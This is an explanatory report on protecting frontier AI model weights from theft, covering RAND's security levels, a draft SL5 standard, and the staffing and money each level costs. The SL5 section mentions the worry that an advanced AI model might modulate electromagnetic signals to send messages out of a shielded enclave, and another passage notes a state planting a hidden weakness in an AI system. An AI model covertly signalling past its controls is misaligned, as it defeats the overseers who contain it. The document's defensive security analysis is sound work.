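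Cloud computing works in a similar way. A startup that rents computers does not have to hire guards or replace broken disks, but it remains responsible for much of what happens on those computers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this division "shared responsibility". Salesforce's training course *Learn the AWS Shared Responsibility Model* explains that AWS protects the buildings and manages the hardware. AWS's other duties depend on the service. Its *Shared responsibility* distinguishes between a virtual machine, on which customers install their own software, and managed services such as file storage.

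| Duty | Virtual machine | Managed storage |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | AWS | AWS |
| Operating system and its security updates | Customer | AWS |
| Data and the choice of encryption options | Customer | Customer |
| Accounts and permissions | Customer | Customer |
| Training the customer's employees | Customer | Customer |

A startup with few engineers can therefore reduce its work by choosing managed services, which leave it fewer operating systems to patch. Under every option in the table, though, it still has to decide who may access what and protect its own secrets, such as the access keys that programs use instead of passwords.

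Cloud customers often make security mistakes. In one case RAND cites, a badly configured AWS storage area exposed data on 123 million American households. In another, a programmer scanned every package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and found 57 working AWS keys. Better guards at Amazon's data centres would not have prevented either problem. Small companies can prevent such mistakes cheaply, but only if somebody regularly looks for them.

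Ordinary cloud services are also not enough above SL2. At SL3, RAND wants the weights kept on a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as the separate cloud that AWS runs for government work. The machines that store the weights must not run other organizations' programs, although cloud providers commonly share machines between customers. The company must also guard the premises itself or use a high-end security service, rather than rely on the building's owner. A small startup could perhaps rent all of this, but not as part of a standard cloud service. Renting also still leaves some risk, because large providers suffer breaches too.

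### Companies with less to steal

Some young companies argue instead that they don't need the same protection. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no reason to hide them. RAND agrees that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. Its report also excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and its security levels are meant for frontier developers.

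A company far behind the frontier can make a similar argument. A criminal group has little reason to spend $1 million stealing a model when a better one is available for free. The company would do better to spend its money on its product, or on protecting its customers, than on special hardware to stop the most capable states from stealing its weights.

This is a good argument against copying all of SL3 or SL4, but it justifies skipping very little of SL2. RAND's summary lists 40 measures that are new at that level. Only eight fall under weight security, and two more are about making the model resist manipulation. The other 30 cover areas such as passwords, software updates, suppliers, staff training and the response to a break-in. Even some of those eight protect more than weights. The hardware-key rule, for instance, also covers code that affects security.

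Those 30 measures matter because the company still has other things worth stealing. It may hold its customers' conversations and documents, along with credentials that give access to their systems. It also rents expensive computers, which criminals can use. In one of RAND's cases, intruders used Tesla's computing resources to mine cryptocurrency. Many attackers scan the internet for known flaws and attack whatever they find, regardless of how well the victim's model performs.

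A company that publishes its model's weights still has to protect them from tampering, because if an intruder replaced the public file with an altered version, everyone who downloaded it would get the altered model. Until release, the weights are also as secret as any other company's, and the methods behind the next model may stay secret for longer. RAND says the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

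Small companies can also give attackers a way into larger ones. A frontier laboratory may use a startup's software to manage its data or test its models, and an intruder who controls that software may get past defences that would have stopped a direct attack. RAND's examples of attacks through suppliers include incidents involving Okta, which manages logins for other firms, and PyTorch, free software widely used to build AI models. The Okta breach affected hundreds of its customers. In the PyTorch case, in December 2022, attackers compromised code that the software depended on.

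That is why SL2 includes supplier reviews, and why RAND expects an SL3 company's supply chain to be about as secure as the company itself. A startup that sells to a frontier laboratory would need to meet the laboratory's standard to keep the contract, even if it has no valuable model.

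## The view that the highest levels are beyond any single company

A young company can rent much of what SL2 requires, and a rich laboratory could probably reach SL3 with effort. At SL4 and SL5 the opponent is a state, and a company can't buy everything it would need to stop one. Chips with all the necessary protections don't exist yet, and only governments can run some of the background checks on job applicants. A company that pursued these levels alone might also lose ground to rivals that did not. On this view, reaching the top levels requires chip makers, competitors and governments to act as well.

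### What SL4 adds

Leading intelligence agencies hold many "zero-days", software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so can't fix. A company facing them needs defences that still work after its software has failed. One of the simplest is a slow cable, which limits how quickly data can leave. For SL4, RAND suggests that all connections out of the protected area around the weights should together carry no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At that rate, even an intruder who controlled every computer inside would need about 20 years to send out the whole file.

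But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well, and that a quarter of some models might be dangerous on its own. If the original used 16 bits per weight, a quarter of a 4-bit copy would be a sixteenth the size of the original file and would take 15 months to steal. RAND therefore advises companies to set such limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size.

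The limit is also awkward for any company with customers. At 1.6 kilobytes a second, a protected area can send out roughly 260 words of plain text per second. That might be enough for one machine, but RAND also allows the protected area to be a whole data centre, which may serve millions of people. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some thinking them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thinking them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both sides could be partly right, since a laboratory that uses a model only internally can work with a much slower connection than one that sells access to it.

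Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. A sealed area of the chip generates its own encryption key and never reveals it. Inside this area, the chip decrypts the weights, runs only audited and signed code, and releases only the model's answer. In 2024, the versions available on AI chips did not protect against physical tampering.

SL4 also requires the company to audit the code built into all its hardware, and RAND names network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps. Only programs that have passed a thorough review may run on sensitive machines. RAND expects popular machine-learning software to fail this review because it relies on so many other packages, so the company would have to make a very large effort to secure it or write its own.

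The levels also require independent layers of defence: two for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold even when all the others have failed, and RAND treats the failure of one layer in testing as a failure of the whole system. An attacker with a 50 percent chance of beating each layer would have a 25 percent chance of getting through two layers, about 6 percent for four and 0.4 percent for eight. But an attacker with a 90 percent chance against each layer would still get through all eight 43 percent of the time. These figures also hold only if the layers fail independently, and in a real company several may depend on the same chip or the same administrator.

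Some of the changes affect how the company is run. RAND recommends that staff with direct access to the weights go through a programme like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, if possible with help from counterintelligence agencies. The company would also vet its investors and let its security team veto product decisions, which founders might find hard to accept.

### What SL5 adds

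The first of RAND's two options for storing the weights at SL5 is to keep them on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave it in any form, and several people must approve each transfer. Nobody works with the system alone. Armed guards protect the area, and staff frequently inspect the machines for drill holes and swapped cables. If an important service breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find out why.

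The second option is a sealed, tamper-proof module that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for exporting them. Companies already protect some extremely sensitive encryption keys in a similar way, including the master keys behind secure websites. RAND considers this far more robust than the other approaches it describes and expects every SL5 model that serves users to need it, but in 2024 it knew of no such module for AI models. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly without leaking any of the weights. Designers would also have to decide how to copy a model from one module to another and how freely researchers could modify it.

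RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", but it had deliberately left out solutions that required novel research or might not be feasible. The missing parts therefore looked like engineering that nobody had done yet, although some of it could take years. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, was hopeful for the same reason. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said that the problem required no new fundamental science, though the research and development might take five years.

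Interest in the sealed module has continued. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Its ranking by importance put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, confidential computing fourth, partnerships between government and companies sixth, and the module eighth. Gekker and colleagues argue that a few private laboratories face state threats too large for any one company, and that some defences need public money because no company could justify them commercially. The module fits that description well because every laboratory could use the design once somebody had paid for it.

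It may still be poor value in the short run. In a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness, the top six were cheaper projects, such as a public library of security guidance and shared incident response plans.

### A draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn RAND's outline into detailed requirements. They published version 0.1 in March for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together about 100 specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. They thank Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, though neither necessarily endorses everything in the draft.

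The draft is mainly meant for a laboratory whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be worth more when used inside the company than when sold as a product. It would then serve no outside customers, which makes isolation easier to accept. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would still need something like RAND's sealed module.

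The design has an outer zone, an air-gapped network that can link several sites through encrypted lines, and inside it "weight enclaves", which contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Its computers run only code that has been tested and signed, so a researcher can't open a coding session there to experiment. AI models may run experiments more freely in the outer zone, inside confined environments. A slow connection between the zones limits how fast the weights could leak, and the company can use less of that connection's capacity by sending out a model's final answer without its long intermediate reasoning.

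The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, and wireless devices are banned. Spies can sometimes reconstruct data from the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off, so the racks in an enclave need shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI model might vary the signals to send messages out.

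Staff fall into five tiers, from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the form US officials complete for a security clearance, and the top two tiers are also interviewed. The company repeats its checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Only top-tier staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

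Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but are not sure it is enough. It also creates a risk. Ladish points out that the government's clearance form covers debts, relationships and foreign contacts, and that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million of the US government's personnel records. A laboratory that collected the same information would have to protect a file containing much of what a spy needs for blackmail.

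AI chips are another weak point. At SL5, a chip must be able to block the rest of the computer from reading or changing its memory, encrypt everything it sends to other chips and resist physical attack. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and Nvidia's security model excludes physical attacks.

Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining approved operations in a harmful way. RAND's discussion of SL3 gives the example of a program that reads one weight, which looks harmless but lets anyone who runs it often enough copy the entire model. One possible solution is for the chip to check that operations happen in an approved order. Another is to allow only larger blocks of operations tested as a whole. Features like order checking have to be in the chip's design before manufacturing begins, so laboratories need to request them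 years in advance.

### Preparing to switch

The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, but does not expect them to adopt it now. Version 0.1 therefore covers only the work that takes longest, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. This is a sensible way to limit the disruption of starting early, because a company can prepare the building while its researchers go on working normally. RAND similarly advises companies that must climb several levels quickly to start the slow parts of the higher levels while finishing the lower ones.

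But the schedule may be too slow, since a laboratory could have a model that can do AI research before it has a secure place to keep it. Thiergart and colleagues themselves cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might build its own successor within one or two years.

Switching late also does not undo earlier thefts. A foreign government that copied the training code under SL2 would still have it. A spy hired three years earlier might by then be a trusted employee, and six months is a short time to find that person among thousands of staff.

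The draft would also make it hard to train one model across several sites. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly, but the draft bars enclaves in different facilities from connecting directly by network. Any transfer too large for the slow connection has to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible. They speculate that some kinds of training might need to combine updates only once a day, so that somebody could carry the disks between sites.

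The rule exists because nobody has shown that a long-distance line can be secured against the strongest states. For ordinary links between facilities, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether such a line would also be safe enough for the enclaves. The answer matters commercially because a laboratory limited to training at one site might have to settle for a smaller model than a rival that could combine three.

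The table sorts some of the main needs by who could meet them. Most come from Thiergart and colleagues' draft and Gekker and colleagues' agenda.

| What the laboratory needs | Who has to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network, slow connections, shielded rooms | The laboratory | It can build these itself, given money and time |
| Chips with stronger protections | Chip makers | The features must be part of the original design |
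| Fuller background checks | Government | Private checks can use only sources that are legally open to them |
| The strongest US-certified encryption devices | Government | Only agencies and their contractors can get them |
| Warnings about particular state attackers | Intelligence agencies | Much of the information is classified |
| Similar security at rival laboratories | Rivals or government | One company can't impose it on another |

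SL5 as a whole is beyond any single company, but some parts of it are not, so a laboratory that has done nothing about the first row can't blame the government.

### The cost of going first

Even a laboratory that could get everything in the table except the last row might decide against SL5. Ladish guessed that reaching it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that this was a rough figure. If two laboratories each spend $30 billion a year and only one puts a third into security, it has $20 billion left for everything else while its rival still has $30 billion. If both do it, neither falls behind the other, so each might accept that arrangement and still refuse to go first. Slower research would add to the disadvantage of going first.

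Being the first company to reach this level of security may also not be worth the cost. If two laboratories have equally good models and only one is secure, a foreign government will steal from the other. The public is then hardly safer, though the secure company has protected its own code and ideas.

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, makes the competitive argument in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP). He also gives an example of harm that a company would barely notice, in which a foreign state might plant a hidden weakness in an AI system and save it for a war. The company's profits would not suffer until then.

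This argument is strong for SL5 and weaker for the lower levels. Companies want to protect valuable property, and Ladish thought their existing incentives might take them to SL3, and a few to SL4. The Task Force also shows that rivals can share some of the early work without waiting for a law. No laboratory gains an advantage from a secure building design that they all have. Moving one laboratory's researchers into such a building comes later and is harder.

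### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo wants the US government to pay for much of the preparation. Over two to three years, the White House would coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the public research funders. Their work would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared security operations. For example, government researchers would develop ways to replace insecure code automatically, and agencies would release some of their anti-tampering technology to chip makers.

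The most ambitious part of Nevo's proposal is building new secure facilities. He says that no existing facility can make full use of a frontier AI system and also defend it against the most capable states. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch, and finally full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these centres and operate them with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories. The pilot sites could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need much better protection than its developer had planned.

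The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, exploiting undisclosed software flaws and trying to enter the buildings. Companies can't buy equivalent tests, because commercial testers do not have the same tools. The attacks would also provide evidence about whether the defences work. RAND's levels, which are based on expert judgement, still lack that evidence.

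Like the Task Force, Nevo presents his plan as a way to create options. He argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI down, since companies need not use them immediately. That is true of a research programme, but a data centre costing tens of billions is expensive to leave unused, and once it is built there will be pressure to put models in it.

Government ownership also has a drawback. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and warns that companies find it much harder to protect models from intelligence services that use the state's power in their own country. Moving a model into a government building protects it from foreign spies by giving the company's own government more control over it, so some companies and citizens will reasonably want to know the terms first.

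### Whether SL4 and SL5 are needed, or possible

If the experts who told RAND that SL3 would suffice are right, the sprint is mostly unnecessary and a rich laboratory can secure its weights by itself. This view has some merit, because SL3 already stops even authorized staff from reading the weights directly, and a thousand specialists would still need some way to get access.

SL3 mostly enforces its limits with software, where a state's stock of zero-days is most useful. Judging by RAND's scores, there are also eight attack methods that probably only states could carry out, including planting a job candidate. RAND gives crime syndicates the lowest score for this method, but gives ordinary state operations a 40 to 60 percent chance of success and top-priority ones more than 80 percent. SL3 includes background checks, but a state can prepare a candidate whose background looks clean. These scores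 assume a victim with SL1 protections, so they don't prove that SL3 would fail, but they make it hard to believe that a company could defend against a state the same way it defends against criminals.

The experts at the other extreme, who thought no defence would work against the strongest states, can point to breaches at US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme. Ladish adds the example of the F-35 fighter. China stole part of its designs through less secure contractors, although the US had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property and badly wanted to protect it.

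Public cases can't settle whether a single company can reach the highest levels, because they leave out most of the evidence. Successful defences rarely make the news, and many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

The claim that nothing can stop advanced states also holds defences to too high a standard. Ladish explains that these states can break into almost any target, but doing so is expensive and each use of a zero-day risks revealing it, so they have to choose their targets. A defence that turns a one-year operation into a four-year one has achieved a lot if the stolen model is out of date by then. RAND's definition of SL5 is similarly modest, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. This argument is weaker for research ideas, which a person can memorise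 and take elsewhere.

Much of the case for SL5 also comes from a small group. Nevo led the 2024 report, wrote the sprint proposal and is a senior author of the 2026 agenda. Dan Lahav, his co-author on both reports, is a founder of Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from several of the agenda's recommendations. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and their independent reviewers knew about it. The group is well informed, but its documents shouldn't count as separate confirmations of one another.

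Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them is cut to perhaps a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network and up to 20 to make copies. Better interfaces would make the exact numbers less important, because more researchers could use a model without being able to take it.

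Confidential computing had overwhelming support across these camps, as did modern, well-run security infrastructure that lets a company see and control what happens on its own systems. A company has to wait for chip makers to finish confidential computing, but the infrastructure is largely SL2 work that it can start without them.

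## What each level costs in money and staff

RAND's benchmarks describe the security team for each level and usually give its size, but they don't include prices. No AI company appears to have published what it spent to reach a particular level, so team size is the best available basis for estimating cost.

The table applies RAND's team sizes to a startup of 50 people and a laboratory of 3,000. It uses an assumed cost of $300,000 a year for each security employee, including benefits and equipment. That figure is an invented round number, and experienced specialists may cost much more.

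| Level | Security team | Yearly cost, company of 50 | Yearly cost, company of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | May be one person | $0.3 million | At least $0.3 million |
| SL2 | Qualified team on call at all hours, internal or external | $1.8 million for one staffed post | $1.8 million for one staffed post |
| SL3 | 24 people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger | $7.2 million | $45 million |
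| SL4 | About 100 people or more | More people than it has | $45 million |
| SL5 | No number given | Unknown | Unknown |

These sums leave out software, guards and buildings, and the time that security rules take from everyone else.

SL1 is cheap because RAND expects little of the security team, which has one member. That person has to handle a rudimentary breach, work out how the intruder got in, keep up with security news and look for flaws at least once a year. At a small startup, an engineer could do this alongside other work. SL2 is harder to staff this way because someone has to be available every night and weekend.

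### Somebody on duty at all hours

Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. If each is away for eight weeks a year, the company needs five, and a sixth lets it keep the post staffed when somebody resigns. Six people are 12 percent of the staff at a company of 50, 0.2 percent at one of 3,000, and 0.006 percent at one of 100,000.

RAND asks for less than this at SL2, because an on-call team doesn't have to stay awake watching a screen. Four engineers could each be on call one week in four and do other work in between. But all four would need to know how to respond to a break-in, and a startup with one security employee has nobody to share the duty with.

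An outside service is cheaper because several companies share the cost of the same analysts. Suppose six analysts watch over 20 startups of 50 people each. Each startup then pays for 0.3 of an analyst, or $90,000 a year before the service adds its profit. It also needs an employee to take the analysts' calls and decide what to do, which might take half of that person's time. The total is 0.8 of a full-time person, equivalent to 1.6 percent of the startup's staff, compared with 12 percent if it hired six analysts itself.

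The half-employee is easy to forget, but the startup needs someone to answer questions from the outside company's analysts. An analyst can notice at night that somebody is copying a huge file but may not know whether a researcher is supposed to be copying it. If nobody at the startup answers the phone, the analyst must either interrupt work that may be legitimate or let a possible theft continue.

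Sharing analysts also works badly when many customers have an emergency on the same night. That can happen when attackers break into a supplier they all use, as the Okta breach showed. A team of six analysts, with perhaps one on duty at night, can't investigate 20 companies at once.

Outside help is harder to use at SL3. At that level, RAND bars third-party services from accessing the weights and requires any supplier that could reach other sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. A service that reads a laboratory's logs and can disable its machines probably falls under that second requirement. A startup moving up to SL3 may therefore have to bring the night shift back in-house while its other security costs are rising.

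### What SL2 might cost a startup

Here is a rough first-year budget for a 50-person startup that rents what it can. The prices are invented, but they show which items matter most.

| Item | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Two full-time security employees | $600,000 |
| Outside monitoring and response | $90,000 |
| One penetration test | $50,000 |
| Login, email and device software, at $50 per employee per month | $30,000 |
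| Two hardware keys per employee, at $50 each | $5,000 |
| Total | $775,000 |

If each of the startup's 50 employees costs $300,000, the total is about 5 percent of its spending on staff, or the cost of two or three more engineers. That is a noticeable expense, but a startup that can already pay 50 people could probably afford it.

More than three-quarters of the money goes to the two security employees, and doing without one of them would cut the total by almost 40 percent. A startup trying to save money will therefore be tempted to buy the products and hire nobody to maintain them. It would then have the forgotten servers and outdated permissions that SL2 is supposed to prevent.

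The cost is also only slightly lower for a smaller company. A 20-person startup that also employed two security staff would pay about $754,000, or an eighth of its spending on staff. It would more likely employ only one and accept that some reviews will be late.

### Two dozen people at SL3

At SL3, RAND's two staffing rules give the same security team size, 24, for a company of 480 people. The team stays at 24 for smaller companies, so a startup of 50 would have only 26 people left to build its product.

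Much of the work at this level depends little on how many people the company employs. Staffing one post at all hours takes six of the 24 people. Others test the defences continuously, review sensitive actions before they go ahead, and inspect samples of the data entering and leaving the systems that hold the weights. Some may set traps, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when opened, although many experts told RAND that such traps don't work.

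Routine checks also take staff time. Everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems goes through extensive screening every six months. If 100 people have access and each screening takes a day, that is 200 days of work a year, nearly a full-time job. RAND also calls for frequent searches of the premises for intruders, for example every hour. At ten minutes each, hourly searches would take 1,460 hours a year, which is most of another full-time job. Guards would probably do the searches, and they may not count towards the 24.

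The team needs members who have worked in security at several leading organizations, and someone with hands-on experience of state attackers. A startup therefore can't meet the requirement just by moving its own engineers into security.

The number 24 is a rough guide. RAND refers to a team's "capacity", which may include contractors, and it allows a company to reach the same goal by other means. A startup with one model on a small dedicated network also has less to monitor than a laboratory with dozens of models. Still, it seems unlikely that five people could do all of this work.

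Judging the security team against headcount may also exaggerate how extravagant it is, because a small AI startup can own a very expensive model. If a company of 50 had spent $78 million training a model, the estimate RAND cites for GPT-4, a $7.2 million security team would cost about 9 percent of that each year. That could be worth paying while the model is ahead of its rivals, but it clearly would not be for a startup whose model cost $2 million to train.

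SL3 also requires attacks by an outside team of elite testers. RAND asks for "substantial funding", access to the company's code and designs, and employee credentials so the testers can act as a dishonest insider. It gives no figure for the funding. The recommendation is sensible, but Dan Lahav's company Irregular could profit from it.

### 262 controls in six to 12 months

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out a much more detailed version of SL3. It proposes 262 security controls, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, against 31 methods of attack that criminals or insiders could feasibly use. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. It funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts rather than a client's fee.

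That timetable requires a company to finish five controls a week if it takes the full year, or ten a week if it takes six months. If the average control takes one person two weeks, the whole set would take 524 weeks of work, or about 12 people for a year if each works 44 weeks. Those 12 people would be 0.4 percent of the staff at a laboratory of 3,000 and 24 percent at a startup of 50.

The true average could be very different. One control might be a written rule that takes an afternoon to draft, while another might require new software that every researcher has to use. If the average were five weeks, the company would need 30 people for the year. The laboratory could still find them fairly easily, but the startup would have to stop doing almost everything else.

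The expense also continues after the list is finished, because somebody has to keep the controls working as the company changes. The 12 people in this example are therefore better counted as permanent staff than as a one-year project team.

Protecting research ideas costs extra. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 methods of attack on ideas and 38 on weights, and leave each company to decide which ideas to protect. That decision may affect the total cost more than prices do. A laboratory could keep three critical projects in separate compartments at moderate cost, but doing the same for every experiment would require far more administrators and generate many more requests for access.

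### What Anthropic has reported

In May 2024, Anthropic wrote in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* that around 8 percent of its employees were working on "security-adjacent areas", after a "surge of effort" to build defences against non-state attackers. The company expected that share to grow.

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimated that the company's next security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security and security-adjacent tasks. Anthropic put ASL-3 into force the same month, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

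For a laboratory of 3,000, Anthropic's estimate means 150 to 300 people, or $45 million to $90 million a year at $300,000 each. The lower end matches RAND's 5 percent. That is encouraging, but the two figures are not fully independent, because Anthropic's policy lists RAND's 2024 report among the guidance it follows and RAND interviewed senior staff of frontier AI companies.

The figures also cover different things. RAND's covers the security team, while Anthropic's also includes undefined "security-adjacent" work, which might mean managing laptops or checking compliance with privacy law. The broader scope makes Anthropic's share look larger.

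ASL-3 has a narrower goal than SL3. It covers only "basic" insider risk, from employees without even temporary access to the systems that process the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders who do have access. ASL-3 also excludes about ten of the strongest non-state groups, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. A laboratory meeting all of SL3 might therefore need more people than Anthropic estimated, even if some of those Anthropic counted would not belong to the security team RAND describes.

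The 5 to 10 percent staffing figure is Anthropic's own unaudited estimate, and the company benefits from looking careful. The estimate is still some evidence of the staff required, because Anthropic had to find people to do the work.

Anthropic's percentage doesn't transfer well to small companies. For a startup of 50 people, it gives a security staff of three to five, while RAND's estimate is 24. Anthropic was estimating its own needs, and some staffing, such as a night shift, can't be scaled down in proportion to a company's size.

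Counting security staff also misses some of the work. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic wrote that reaching ASL-3 would change "every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". The security team had already spent significant time working with researchers to keep them productive under the new rules. Anthropic found multiparty authorization fairly easy to introduce because its staff were used to reviewing one another's work. A company without that habit would probably need longer to persuade people.

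### The 2026 catch-up

Keeping a steady share of staff on security may not be enough when a company grows or its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push to strengthen its defences that began in early April 2026, almost a year after ASL-3 took effect. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences because its newest model was a more attractive target, it was using AI agents more, and it was building new infrastructure quickly.

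Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, they did about 38 years of work, which would cost $11 million at $300,000 per year of work. Only part of that was for security, since some of the work went to reliability and privacy. Pausing features probably cost Anthropic more than the wages, but it has not published an estimate.

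Among other things, the teams reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure. As with Google's network, part of the cost came from changing a large company that was already running. A startup can avoid some of that cost by setting stricter defaults from the beginning.

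Anthropic expects many of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in security and other areas, to need large efforts across many departments. A laboratory that budgets only for its security team will underestimate the cost of such projects, because most of the people doing the work may be on other teams.

### Paying somebody to check

Companies also have to pay outsiders to check whether their security works. SL2 already includes an accredited penetration test. Under ASL-3, Anthropic planned an independent review of its risk assessment, an audit of a sample of its controls and regular tests by well-known experts. Neither Anthropic nor RAND gives a price for any of this.

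US defence contractors face a similar expense on a much larger scale. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) requires contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to show that they protect it. The department created the programme to rely less on contractors vouching for their own security.

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 includes the measures behind CMMC's upper levels. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and many contractors must have an independent assessor check them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 more, which government assessors check. The total of 134 is about half of RAND's 262 controls, although the two lists may divide up the work differently.

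Even this programme lets a contractor pass Level 2 provisionally with a score of 80 percent if the missing items are of a permitted kind. The contractor must then fix them within 180 days. AI companies could use a similar arrangement to reach a security level in stages, without claiming full compliance before they achieve it.

Assessors are in short supply. The Department of Defense expected about 8,350 medium-sized and large organizations to need an independent Level 2 assessment. It predicted only 135 assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth, for a four-year total of 7,512. The department phased in the requirements partly to allow time to train enough assessors. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, but assessors who can judge whether a researcher's access to model weights is safe may be harder to find than those who can check an ordinary office network.

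Certification prices can also understate what a company will spend. DefenseScoop reports that the proposed rule included one-off and recurring engineering costs for the extra Level 3 requirements because earlier rules had not imposed them. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 Level 2 requirements because contractors were already supposed to meet them. A company starting from nothing has to pay for that security as well as the certificate. A Level 3 contractor also needs a separate assessment for each information system that handles the protected data, so keeping the data in one system saves money.

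The Defense Department recognized that these costs weigh more heavily on small companies, and it planned a three-year rollout partly to limit the financial impact on them (Friedman, 2025, *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*). The added time helps small firms spread the expense but does not reduce the number of requirements.

### Why budget shares mislead

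Companies often judge a security budget as a share of their spending on information technology. This measure works poorly for a frontier laboratory, because computing costs so much more than staff. A tenth of a $30 billion technology budget would be $3 billion, enough to employ 10,000 security staff at $300,000 each. At the same cost per person, RAND's figure of 150 security staff for a laboratory of 3,000 people would come to $45 million, or 0.15 percent of that budget.

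A laboratory might have as many security staff as RAND recommends and still look negligent beside a bank that spends a much larger share of its budget on security. A large dollar figure can also be misleading. A laboratory could truthfully announce that it spent $100 million on security when most of the money went on one expensive building and nobody was reviewing permissions. The share of employees who work on security is a better measure, if the company explains whom it counts.

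Comparisons with Google and Microsoft are even harder. For a firm of 100,000 people, RAND's 5 percent comes to 5,000 security employees, who would cost $1.5 billion a year. Most of them would protect email, cloud customers and office networks rather than model weights, and the firm would employ many of them even if it had no AI laboratory.

Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to publish a separate figure for protecting its AI models. A company-wide security total would include protecting customers and perhaps developing the security products that both firms sell, and it would also be good advertising for those products. Such a total could show that a firm has many experts to draw on, but not how many of them work on protecting the model weights.

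### SL4 and SL5

A well-funded laboratory may not need a larger security team to move from SL3 to SL4. At SL3, security staff should make up 5 percent of employees, so a company with more than 2,000 employees already needs more than 100 of them. RAND asks for about 100 at SL4, where the 5 percent rule still applies because each level includes everything below it.

SL4 requires much more skilled staff than SL3. SL3 requires one person with hands-on experience of state attackers, while SL4 requires at least ten, with experience of both attack and defence. The SL4 team also needs a significant number of top experts who can find zero-days of worldwide importance. If a laboratory paid 20 such people $1 million each instead of $300,000, its wage bill would rise by $14 million. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily pay that. The main difficulty is finding the experts, because intelligence agencies, security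 firms and rival laboratories also want to hire them.

RAND also says that a company at SL4 should spend a "nonnegligible portion" of its annual budget on security, but doesn't suggest a figure. Jeffrey Ladish roughly guesses that SL5 would take a third of the budget. SL4 and SL5 could therefore cost a laboratory with a yearly budget of $30 billion anywhere from tens of millions of dollars, for the team alone, to $10 billion for everything. Because the range is so wide, a laboratory that calls SL4 unaffordable should have to show its own estimate.

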